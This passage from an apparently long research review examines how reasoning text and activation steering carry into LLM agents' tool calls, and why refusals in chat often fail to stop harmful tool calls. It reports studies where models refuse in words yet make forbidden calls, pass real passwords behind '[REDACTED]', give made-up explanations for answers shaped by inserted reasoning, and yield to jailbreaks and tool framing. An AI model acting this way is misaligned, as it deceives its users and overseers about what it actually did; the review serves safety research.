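Text and steering also seem to work better together. If their effects were independent, the two would have reversed 68% of refusals (1 − 0.61 × 0.52). Together they reversed 94%, which suggests that they reinforced each other or worked on different requests. The study did not include a run that steered only the reasoning and kept the stored activations, but such a run would probably reverse between 48% and 94% of refusals. Tak and colleagues steered only the reasoning in their study of economic choices, but they did not separate the effect of the text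 from that of the stored activations.

The 48% comes from 100 requests to one model, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The steering also pushed only from refusal toward compliance, whereas a safety control would usually push the other way. In the samples that Yang and colleagues inspected, the new reasoning left out the ethical objections in the original. They did not check whether this was true of the other samples, or whether removing the objections alone would change the answer.

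### What the text carries

Text can carry a change even when it conflicts with what a model would normally say. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, used 50 requests for lists on which models almost always name a certain item, such as Einstein among the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They began the model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to leave that item out, and the model then continued reasoning and answered. Some sentences gave a hateful reason, and others gave a mild one. Afterwards, they asked the model why the item was missing:

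| Model | Named the item, no insertion | Named it, hateful reason | Named it, mild reason | Admitted hateful reason | Admitted mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasoning usually changed the answer, but the models seldom gave it as the cause, except for Qwen3-235B when the inserted reasons were mild. They typically made up another explanation, such as wanting a more diverse list. An agent could likewise follow a corrected plan and then give the user a false account of it, so controlling the reasoning doesn't guarantee an honest final answer. However, these insertions were direct orders, and nothing in the request conflicted with them. A plan that contradicted the user's instructions might carry into the next phase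 less often.

### What stored activations carry

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, measured both routes in the same conversations. They wanted to know whether models act on internal states associated with good and bad feelings. A model wrote six short passages about each of two "zones" with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. A steering vector for good or bad feelings was active during the passages about one zone and off for the other. With steering off, the model then chose the zone in which to continue. Berg and Kaiser compared its choice under the original stored activations, or cache, with its choice after they rebuilt the cache from the text alone:

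margin = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

stored effect = margin with original cache − margin with rebuilt cache

The margin with the rebuilt cache measures the effect of the text. In OLMo-2-32B, both the text effect and the stored effect grew with the dose, and random vectors produced much smaller effects. Berg and Kaiser then had the model write every passage without steering, and added the vector only while it reread the passages about one zone. The stored effect was about as large as before, although steering had not affected the visible text. They found robust stored effects in five of seven models.

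The model had almost no other reason to prefer one zone over the other, so its choice was easy to change. Suppose an agent is undecided between two addresses for the Harlow file. Lowering the wrong address's log-odds margin by 1 reduces its probability from 50% to 27%. If the text already favors the wrong address by a margin of 5, the same change only reduces its probability from 99.3% to 98.2%. Stored activations may therefore matter most when the text doesn't strongly favor either option.

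Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found much weaker effects from stored activations during mathematical reasoning. The method adds a vector at paragraph breaks to stop Qwen3-1.7B from repeatedly doubting its work. It shortened responses to school mathematics problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. To measure the effect on later text, Vitenko replayed 789 steered answers with and without the vector and compared each token's probability in the two runs. The median ratio of the two probabilities was 793 immediately after a steered paragraph break. It was 1.00 for all other tokens, which the vector could reach only through stored activations, and 99.1% of those ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

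Here the vector mainly determined how the next paragraph began, and the rest of the text followed from those opening words. But the remaining 0.9% of tokens amounts to about 22 per answer, and an effect confined to an email address could easily fall within those 22.

Once a change to the model's stored values alters a word, the text can also carry that change forward. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that edits the stored values once, after the model reads the prompt, and doesn't intervene on later tokens. The edit can affect the first new token only through the cache, but it may affect later tokens through the changed text as well. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered one to five tokens, starting at the end of the prompt, and could still influence the format of the final answer after the reasoning. They note that they can't determine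 from their experiments whether the stored activations or the generated text sustained the effect.

Stored activations can also contain correct information when the written reasoning is wrong. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patched activations from single reasoning tokens into runs where the model answered a mathematics problem directly. Some patches led to correct answers even when the original reasoning had been wrong. Correcting the text of an agent's reasoning may therefore not replace all the information the model could use from the original.

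### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues compared the two routes in an agent, gpt-oss-20b, that had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and then moved left, right, up or down. It had no record of its earlier moves.

The first part of the study covers 3,194 decisions and asks whether the agent acted on what it knew. Probes estimated the agent's beliefs about its situation from the last three tokens of the prompt and the last three of the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues also inferred from the agent's choices how much it valued each situation. They combined these estimates in the belief-action gap:

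R = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

Here a is the move the agent made, a′ is any possible move, and g(s, a) is the value of the situation that move a leads to from state s. E is the average over the states the agent might be in, according to the probes. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in one cell and 20% that it is in another. Moving right is worth 5 from the first cell and 0 from the second, or 4 on average. Moving up is worth 2 and 3, or 2.2 on average. If the agent moves up, the gap is 4 − 2.2 = 1.8. A gap of 0 would mean that the agent made the best move given its own beliefs and values.

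| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe accuracy, whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe accuracy, exact location | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe accuracy, location within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Belief-action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Belief-action gap, states left out of probe training | 0.316 | 0.199 |

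After reasoning, the agent's moves were more consistent with its estimated beliefs and values, even though the probes decoded those beliefs less accurately. The last reasoning tokens may contain less information about location because the model is already preparing to state its move. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though it could correctly report that the wall was there, so it did not always use information it had.

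The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values were rough. They predicted 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. The values before and after reasoning also came from separate fits, so the two gaps may not be on exactly the same scale.

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and forced a choice, to find out when it settled on a move. The probability of its eventual move rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. Its preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through, after six changes on average. When the text also announced a decision, the preference almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

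A developer could not wait for this point because it is visible only in hindsight. Even when the agent gave a probability above 90% to the move it eventually made, its preference still had a 9% chance of changing again.

### Changing the agent's move

The researchers then tried to change the agent's move by replacing its reasoning. They paired the grid from one decision with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The agent gave the move that the transplanted reasoning had led to an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made on that grid 13% to 17%.

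Adding a single sentence could also change the agent's move. When the agent gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, a sentence that called its second choice correct switched the move every time. At 95% or above, the sentence still switched the move in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases overall. Telling the agent to disregard transplanted reasoning changed its move in only 5.8% of cases, so a developer shouldn't expect such an instruction to cancel a bad plan.

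Changing the activations worked much less well. Okcu and colleagues edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, just before the agent chose a move. Adding a steering vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector of equal length. Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision never produced the other decision's move. Replacing the whole 12-token state produced that move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

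The two kinds of intervention differed greatly in size. A text transplant replaced all of the agent's reasoning, which changed the activations at every reasoning token and layer. The activation edits covered at most 12 tokens at one layer, while a full piece of reasoning had a median length of 1,480 tokens, so the agent could still draw on the unedited part. The comparison shows that these tokens were a poor place to intervene, but not that replacing text always has a stronger effect.

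### Reading a signal and controlling behavior

The 12 tokens had looked like a promising place to steer because a probe could estimate from them how firmly the agent preferred a move. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on the length of the reasoning. But the steering was meant to change which move the agent preferred, which the probe did not measure. Similarly, a probe might detect that an agent is about to send the Harlow file but be of no use for changing the recipient.

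Even a probe for the right property may rely on information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into many features and compared those that a probe relied on with those that affected the model's true-or-false answers. Changing features that only the probe relied on altered the probe's reading but not the answers, while changing features that mattered to both altered both. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in another kind of network, trained on puzzles. Removing the directions found by probes affected Sudoku and maze results about as much as removing random directions, while interventions on the full state had larger effects.

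Other readable directions do control behavior. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B would call a tool, and steering along the probe's direction could reverse the models' decisions. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along several probe directions had the predicted effects, but the direction for the user's level of expertise had no effect on the output, although it was readable.

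Steering can also fail because the method is faulty. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tried to steer along a probe's gradient, but the setup failed a preplanned check, so the result is not evidence for or against control. In the same study, swapping whole activations did change which candidate answer the model mentioned next. The grid-world study could not run a comparable check on its method because it had no steering vector known to work on its model.

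A signal that offers no control can still tell the harness when to hold a call for review.

### Whether the two studies conflict

In both the refusal and grid-world studies, written reasoning strongly affected what followed. Their results on activations seem to conflict, because steering activations while holding the text fixed reversed 39% of refusals but did no better than chance in the grid world. Differences between the experiments could explain this.

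In the refusal study, steering acted on every token, including those in the answer as the model wrote it. In the grid world, steering covered at most 12 tokens and stopped before the move, so any effect on the move had to pass through stored activations. Refusal also has two broad outcomes and a steering direction that researchers have studied since 2024, while the grid agent chose among four moves and the steering used a direction nobody had tested before. A long answer gives steering many chances to take effect, but the grid agent's move was a single forced choice.

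Researchers could test which difference matters by swapping the methods, steering only the last 12 reasoning tokens in the refusal task and every token in the grid world. If the refusal effect disappeared under the shorter intervention, the intervention's length or location would be the likely explanation. If the effect survived, the task or the quality of the vector would be a more likely explanation.

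### A test across several tool calls

A direct test of carry-over would use the Harlow task and control the text, the stored activations and the steering during the call separately:

| Run | Reasoning text | Stored activations | Steering during call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | Unsteered | Off |
| Stored activations only | Original | Steered | Off |
| Text only | Written under steering | Rebuilt without steering | Off |
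| Both routes | Written under steering | Steered | Off |
| Call only | Original | Unsteered | On |
| Whole turn | Written under steering | Steered | On |

The difference in wrong emails between "both routes" and the baseline would be the full carry-over from reasoning to call. The two rows between them would show the effect of each route alone. Each steered run would need a matching control run with a random vector. To find which sentences cause the text's effect, researchers could adapt a procedure from Macar and colleagues, who transplanted longer and longer openings of a piece of reasoning and sampled 100 answers from each.

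One call would not be enough, because an agent may search for the file, open it, send it and then write a follow-up. Existing work on steering tool choice mostly does not address this problem. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) points out that success in the methods it surveys means a simple switch, such as from one tool to another, and that the tool-choice results come from single-turn menus.

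Researchers could steer only the reasoning before the first tool call, then stop the agent after each later call and have it write the email. They could then compare how often steered and unsteered agents chose the wrong address at each point to see how much of the effect remained.

When an agent makes several tool calls, a change can also carry forward by a third route, because a different search returns different results, which then enter the conversation. Researchers could isolate this route by comparing a test in which both runs get the same tool results with one in which the results can differ. They could also delete the old reasoning between calls, as some harnesses do, to see how much of the effect depended on keeping it.

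The test would have to include harmless tasks too, because changes to stored activations can build up. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tracked steered conversations with Qwen3-8B for 20 turns without clearing the cache. The share of replies that were fluent and expressed the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% with one common method, as the model got stuck repeating itself, but only from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method.

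If the effect of early steering faded after one or two tool calls, the developer would have to steer again in later rounds of reasoning. If it lasted, one early correction might be enough for the whole task, but a mistaken correction would last just as long.

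## Whether refusal in chat carries over to tool calls

An agent can write that it must not share the Harlow file and still call the tool that sends it. Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often models do this in *Mind the GAP* (2026). They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools in six regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law. They asked for things the rules forbid, such as confidential patient records, and usually added a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around safety training). They scored each run separately on whether the model attempted a forbidden call and whether its final message refused.

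Even when the system prompt told the models to check that every action was authorized, they refused in writing but also made a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs. When the prompt instead urged the models to use their tools, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) in which it refused in writing. Claude did so in 7% of the runs in which it refused in writing.

Some of these models may have refused because of what a tool call returned. The final message comes after all the calls, so a model could look up a record, find that it is confidential and then decline to pass it on. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as a violation. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that 167 of the 219 runs contained only one forbidden call, which they consider hard to explain as exploration. But a model that refused after reading a confidential record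 could also have made only one forbidden call.

Other transcripts are harder to explain this way. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced a Social Security number or a password with "[REDACTED]" in its message but included the real value in the arguments of its tool call. In one run, Claude recognized in its reasoning that the prompt was a jailbreak attempt and decided not to bypass any security measures. It then requested four passwords and keys for live systems, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would determine whether they were released.

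Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped the words. The separation can't be complete, because the written safety instruction also made the calls safer, raising the share of runs with no forbidden call from 31% to 73% in GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% in Claude.

Claude's lead came mostly from using tools less. With a neutral prompt, it made no calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, only 11% to 24% were free of forbidden calls across the models, including Claude.

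### What weakens refusal in an agent

Comparing the same request with and without tools measures the gap more cleanly. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, asked two open-weight models to transfer money under a limit of $1,000 per transaction, with a ban on splitting larger sums. In one example, the model without tools declined to transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000. Llama 3.1 70B never recommended a violation in plain text, but with tools it attempted or completed one in up to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was worded. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* reports that presenting harmful requests as tool operations also lowered the refusal rate of a larger commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 81% to 70%.

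These comparisons leave open what causes the change, because an agent's prompt differs from a chat prompt in several ways. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated them. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each task with the tools it requires, and gave eight open-weight models the same tasks under five conditions:

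1. The model is a helpful assistant with no tools and has to answer in prose.
2. The system prompt describes an autonomous agent and urges it to use tools, but there are none.
3. The prompt describes an agent and lists the tools, but the model has to answer in prose.
4. The tools are visible and the system prompt urges the model to use them, but the user's message still asks for prose.
5. The tools are visible and the user's message tells the model to carry out the task with them.

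The table shows how often five of the models refused:

| Model | Plain chat | Agent framing, no tools | Tools visible | Tools visible, system prompt urges use | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 73% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 64% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 85% | 78% |

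Describing the model as an agent had little effect on refusal. Refusal fell in all eight models once they were shown the tools, even though the user had asked for prose. Showing the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, or 35% to 88% when the system prompt also urged tool use. Refusal rates in chat did not reliably predict the size of the drop. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused 94% of requests in plain chat, but when told to act, Llama refused 10% and Gemma refused 78%.

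In the table's chat condition, a judge model decided whether each reply was a refusal, while in the conditions with tools, software checked whether the model had called a tool that the harmful task required. Rodríguez and colleagues accept that differences in wording and scoring could explain part of the gap. The lack of tools in chat could also have caused some refusals, but replies that gave this as their only reason made up at most about 5% of the responses to harmful requests.

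A smaller test by the same group closely resembles the Harlow case. In 250 scenarios, a user asked the model to send someone private information about a third party, which the system prompt forbade. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of these requests when answering in prose, but only 0.4% when told to use the tool. Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate fell less, from 82% to 71%, and gpt-oss-20b's showed no clear change.

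### The format of the tool descriptions

The way a prompt describes its tools may matter as much as what they do. Developers usually write tool descriptions in JSON, a structured format with brackets, field names and data types. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, paired 400 harmful requests with harmless rewrites. They measured the chat refusal direction on 70% of the pairs and used it to score the remaining requests in different prompts. They then tested two changes to the tool descriptions. One replaced the JSON with plain text that had the same meaning, and the other kept the JSON but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones. The table shows how well the chat direction separated harmful from harmless requests (AUROC):

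| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Agent, tools in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent, same tools in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent, JSON with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Plain text restored much of the separation, while removing the meaning of the tools changed little. Chat prompts about as long as the agent prompts scored 0.867 to 0.916, so prompt length was not the main cause.

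They also computed a "schema direction", the average change in activations from plain text to JSON on harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, it pointed away from the refusal direction at every layer. Subtracting it during generation at a dose of 4 raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and lowered harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. At a dose of 8, harmful calls almost disappeared, but 78% of the outputs were malformed.

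A developer can use this finding without steering. Pan and colleagues had the model first judge each request with the tools described in plain text. Approved requests then went to the ordinary agent, with its JSON descriptions. Averaged over four models, the refusal rate for harmful AgentHarm tasks rose from 24% to 71%. The same check with JSON descriptions raised it to 45%, so a little over half of the gain came from using plain text instead of JSON. GPT-5.4-mini, however, refused more often when the check used JSON.

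### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model might comply with a harmful request because it fails to recognize the harm or because recognizing it no longer leads to refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues tested the first possibility by building a harm direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, once in plain chat and once in a tool condition where the model was told to act. The chat direction still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the tool condition, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. Information about harm was therefore still present when the models were about to comply.

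They then compared how often a model refused requests with similar harm scores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model usually refuses in chat when the score is above 1, but with tools only when it is above 4. In both settings, it would refuse a request that scores 5. If a request scores 3, perhaps because it asks for an email that merely seems careless with a client's data, the model would refuse in chat but make the tool call as an agent.

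When told to act with tools, each of the eight models had a measurable threshold, a harm score at which it refused about half the time. In chat, five of them refused more than half of even the least harmful-looking requests in the harmful set, so their thresholds lay below the measured range. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, the models refused 43 to 98 percentage points less often with tools than in chat. The gap was smaller for the highest-scoring requests. Refusal was also generally easier to disrupt with tools than in chat.

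The group next asked whether the same neurons produce the harm signal in chat and in tool calls. Each neuron in an MLP adds a small vector to the residual stream, so they measured how much each neuron pushed toward the harm direction on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. In the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, neurons that contributed strongly in one half of the chat requests also did so in the other half, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. The same was true within the tool requests. Between chat and tools, the correlation was only 0.11 to 0.45.

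To test for a causal difference, they selected the neurons that contributed much more in one setting than in the other and replaced their outputs with the average for harmless requests. In all seven models, replacing the outputs of the neurons selected for chat weakened the harm signal in chat more than replacing those of the neurons selected for tools, and the reverse held in the tool setting. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen neurons of similar strength also had smaller effects. The pattern did not hold consistently for attention heads, and it failed in gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks.

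This is good evidence that chat and tool prompts use partly different neurons to represent harm. But the experiment measured the effect on the harm signal, not on refusal, so it doesn't show that a developer could restore refusal in an agent by acting on the neurons selected for tools.

### Restoring the chat signal in an agent

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested the chat signal more directly by restoring it and checking whether the agent stopped. They used five open-weight models and 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions, one for plain chat, one for an agent with tools, and one for an agent under pressure, such as a claim of special authority. They used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, such as requests for protected health data.

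The most useful measure covers only the requests that a model refused in chat. It gives the share of those that led to an unsafe call in the ordinary agent version:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls among those refused requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

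A high refusal rate in chat did not predict safe calls, and the largest model was not the safest. Command R looks safest partly because it called tools on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe. Adding pressure raised the second figure to 66% in Qwen and 35% in Mistral, but not in the other three. A system prompt with safety reminders lowered the rate in every model, to 3% in Gemma but only to 39% in Qwen.

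The transcripts also include written refusals alongside unsafe calls. When asked to "quietly pull" a patient's record, Gemma replied that it could not do so without a proper access request. In the same turn, it called the tool with an invented patient number and a request for protected data. The experiment never ran the calls, so the refusal could not have been a reaction to their results.

Gupta and colleagues measured each model's refusal direction as the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless chat prompts. In four of the five models, all except Llama, activations scored lower along this direction in the agent version than in the chat version. Within the agent version, a lower score predicted an unsafe call with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. A developer could use the score to flag calls for review, although this would misclassify many calls.

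They then gave each agent prompt the score of its own chat version:

h′ = h + (s_chat − s_agent)·r̂

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and the two s values are the scores. If r̂ is (1, 0), the agent's activation is (2, 4) and the chat score is 5, the result is (5, 4). Everything else about the agent's activation stays the same. This is a form of patching, but it copies one number instead of the whole activation. The table shows what happened to the unsafe calls:

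| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call | Unsafe share of the calls still made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% | 93% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% | 96% |

Restoring the score prevented fewer than half of the unsafe calls in every model except Gemma. The results for Gemma and Command R are less certain, because those two models made unsafe calls on only about one prompt in eight before patching.

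A weak effect could mean that refusal depends on more than this one score, or that the chosen direction was poor. There are some signs that the direction was poor. Removing it made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse less in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Arditi and colleagues had required that removing a refusal direction barely change a model's predictions on harmless prompts, and only Command R's direction met that standard at the chosen layers. But patching also failed to prevent most of Command R's unsafe calls, so a poor direction is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

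### Fewer calls or safer calls

The refusal direction had looked like a promising way to distinguish harmful calls from harmless ones, which vectors for the call rate can't do. The patching results suggest that it, too, acts mainly on whether the model makes a call. Steering gives a clearer test, because the share of harmful requests that lead to an unsafe call is a product of two factors:

P(unsafe call) = P(call) × P(unsafe, given a call)

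A vector that made the agent choose more safely would lower the second factor. One that merely discouraged tool use would lower the first, and would probably do the same for harmless requests. The table gives results from Gupta and colleagues at doses that left the text mostly coherent:

| Model and dose | Any call, harmless requests | Any call, harmful requests | Unsafe share of those harmful-request calls | Unsafe calls, harmful requests |
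|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 0 | 66% | 61% | 88% | 54% |
| Qwen3-14B, 200 | 63% | 48% | 80% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B, 450 | 48% | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B, 0 | 51% | 39% | 70% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B, 5 | 52% | 31% | 56% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B, 11 | 5% | 2% | 25% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 0 | 93% | 77% | 67% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 9 | 71% | 49% | 73% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 20 | 12% | 3% | 80% | 2% |

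In Qwen, a dose of 450 cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24%. If 88% of calls had still been unsafe, the drop in the call rate to 32% would alone have cut the figure to 28%. Fewer calls therefore account for 26 of the 30 points. In Llama, the remaining calls were slightly more likely to be unsafe than before.

Mistral gave the most encouraging result, at a dose of 5. Unsafe calls fell by 10 points, and the model still used its tools as often as before on harmless requests. About half of the drop came from the calls being safer. Raising the dose to 11 stopped nearly all calls, including those on harmless requests. In Gemma, the largest dose that kept the text coherent cut unsafe calls from 12% to 4%, but it also removed 82% of the calls on harmless requests.

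No dose in any of the five models prevented nearly all unsafe calls without either stopping most legitimate tool use or ruining the text. If a firm relied on such a vector to protect the Harlow file, its agent might stop emailing clients. Low doses are more useful, especially if a probe applies them only when a harmful call seems likely. None of these experiments tested whether steering could correct a call rather than prevent it, for example by making an agent replace a stranger's address with the client's.

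### Why the explanations differ

The three studies of activations explain the gap differently. Gupta and colleagues emphasize a weaker refusal signal, while Rodríguez and colleagues emphasize a higher threshold applied to a surviving harm signal. Pan and colleagues describe JSON as pushing the activations away from refusal. The disagreement is partly about names. All three groups subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones, but Rodríguez and colleagues call the result a harm direction and the other two groups call it a refusal direction.

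Two groups got similar results on Llama-3.1-8B but described them differently. Pan and colleagues found that the chat direction's AUROC fell from 0.93 in chat to 0.74 with tools, which they call degraded. Rodríguez and colleagues found that it fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and they call harm "highly decodable" in both settings. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the signal is less clear with tools but still far better than chance.

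Whether the lower score causes the unsafe calls is disputed. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that harm scores usually fell when tools were present. But the activations had moved about as far along randomly chosen directions, so the fall seems to be part of a general shift. A general shift could still cause unsafe calls, because later layers that use the score would get a lower value regardless of changes in other directions. The patching experiment is the better test, and it suggests that the lower score explains only a minority of unsafe calls in most models.

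The refusal direction may also change. Gupta and colleagues measured it again on agent prompts and found a cosine with the chat direction of 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, 0.39 in Command R and 0.21 in Llama-3.1-70B. Rodríguez and colleagues found cosines of 0.22 to 0.71 in their eight models, including 0.26 in the same Llama model. At a cosine near 0.2, a chat vector is poorly suited to steering, but it may still be useful for detection. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was 0.22, yet the chat direction reached an AUROC of 0.81 with tools.

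The angle can differ between types of task within the same model. For the two Gemma-4 models, the cosine was 0.22 to 0.25 on harmful tasks and 0.65 to 0.67 on the privacy scenarios. The angle also doesn't predict how much refusal drops when a model has tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B had the same cosine of 0.22, but the refusal rate was 90% lower with tools than in chat for Llama and 29% lower for Gemma.

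A rotated direction can also look like a higher threshold. Suppose that in chat, a model refuses when the first number in its activation is above 3. With tools, it refuses when 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second is above 3. If the second number is 0 for some request, the first now has to be above 5. A researcher who measured only the first number would conclude that the threshold had risen from 3 to 5, when only the direction had changed.

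A push toward tool calls would have the same appearance. If s is the harm score, c is the strength of the push and θ is the threshold in chat, then

s − c > θ is the same condition as s > θ + c

so a constant push of size c raises the apparent threshold by c. This reading fits several results. Gong and colleagues found that a template for writing tool calls made calling the default in Qwen3-8B, and the JSON experiments found that format matters more than meaning. It would also explain why restoring the refusal score is often too little, since the push toward calling remains. But no experiment has measured such a push and the refusal signal together in the same harmful requests, so this is a plausible explanation and not an established one.

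Researchers could test this by restoring the chat refusal score in some runs, subtracting the push toward calling tools in others, and doing both in a third group. If subtracting the push returned the refusal threshold to its chat level without changing the harm score, a competing tendency to act would be the better explanation. If only a direction measured on agent prompts worked, the model would be using a different encoding for those prompts.

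### From contexts to phases

The activation experiments compare chat with agent contexts, not the reasoning, tool call and final answer within one turn. Rodríguez and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the refusal signal was already weaker when the turn began. That is a reason to recalibrate a control for agents, as Pinto's half-effect doses also suggest, but not to switch it on at the tool call.

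Both groups also switched off reasoning where they could. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which reasoned between the measured token and the call. Reasoning might help a model identify an address as a stranger's, or it might produce a justification for sending the email anyway. These results don't show which would happen more often.

Cartagena and Teixeira compare tool calls and final messages within a run, and most of their models could reason first, but they observed only behavior. They propose training probes on the tokens of tool calls and of written refusals. However, models usually make harmful calls in conversations where they have not decided to refuse, so a difference between the two sets of tokens could come from whether the model decided to refuse rather than from whether it was calling a tool or writing a message.

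Researchers could avoid this by continuing the same reasoning in two ways. They would give gpt-oss-20b an email tool and a tool for reporting a problem to a supervisor, let it reason about the Harlow request, and save the conversation where the reasoning ends. In one copy, they would add the marker that opens a final answer, which should contain either the wording of the email or a refusal. In the other, they would add the marker that opens a tool call. The original prompt would explain both formats so that the instructions are the same in both copies.

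The two copies would have the same tools, reasoning and stored activations. In the call copy, the model could refuse by choosing the reporting tool, without leaving the tool-call phase. Researchers would repeat this with requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful and plot each copy's refusal rate against the harm score at the end of the reasoning. If the model started refusing at a higher harm score in the call copy, that would be evidence that the phases differ. Similar curves would suggest that differences in refusal between chat and tool calls come from the context instead.

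They could then add the same refusal vector from the marker onward and find the half-effect dose in each copy, counting both refusals and correct emails. Forcing a marker can put the model in a phase it would not have entered otherwise, so they would also need to compare forced calls with unforced ones. A larger half-effect dose in the call copy would justify raising the dose when a call begins. If the vector worked equally well in both copies but mostly blocked legitimate emails, changing the dose by phase would not solve the problem.

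## What a control on one phase leaves uncovered

Suppose someone asks the agent to send Harlow's bank details to a stranger, and a control stops it from calling the email tool. The agent could still print the details in its answer, and the person could paste them into an email. This is displacement, in which harm that a control blocks in one phase reappears in another. If the control were only on the final answer, it would come too late to stop an email the agent had already sent.

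### Harm with and without a tool call

Most studies of agents count harmful tool calls, so they would miss harm that moves into the answer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) counted harmful responses whether or not the model had called a tool. It gave seven open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 requests named a page and asked the model to use it for something harmful. The models saw only the page's address until they called the tool, and every model that called it got the same stored copy. For comparison, the models also received requests to summarize the same pages.

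GPT-4o scored each final response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The total rate of harm has two parts:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm, given a call) + P(no call) × P(harm, given no call)

An evaluation that looks only at tool use measures the first part. Mistral-7B would do very well on it, because it called the tool on only 23 of the 296 harmful requests (7.8%). All 23 calls led to harmful responses. But the model often answered from its own knowledge, and 176 of the 273 responses without a call (64.5%) were harmful too:

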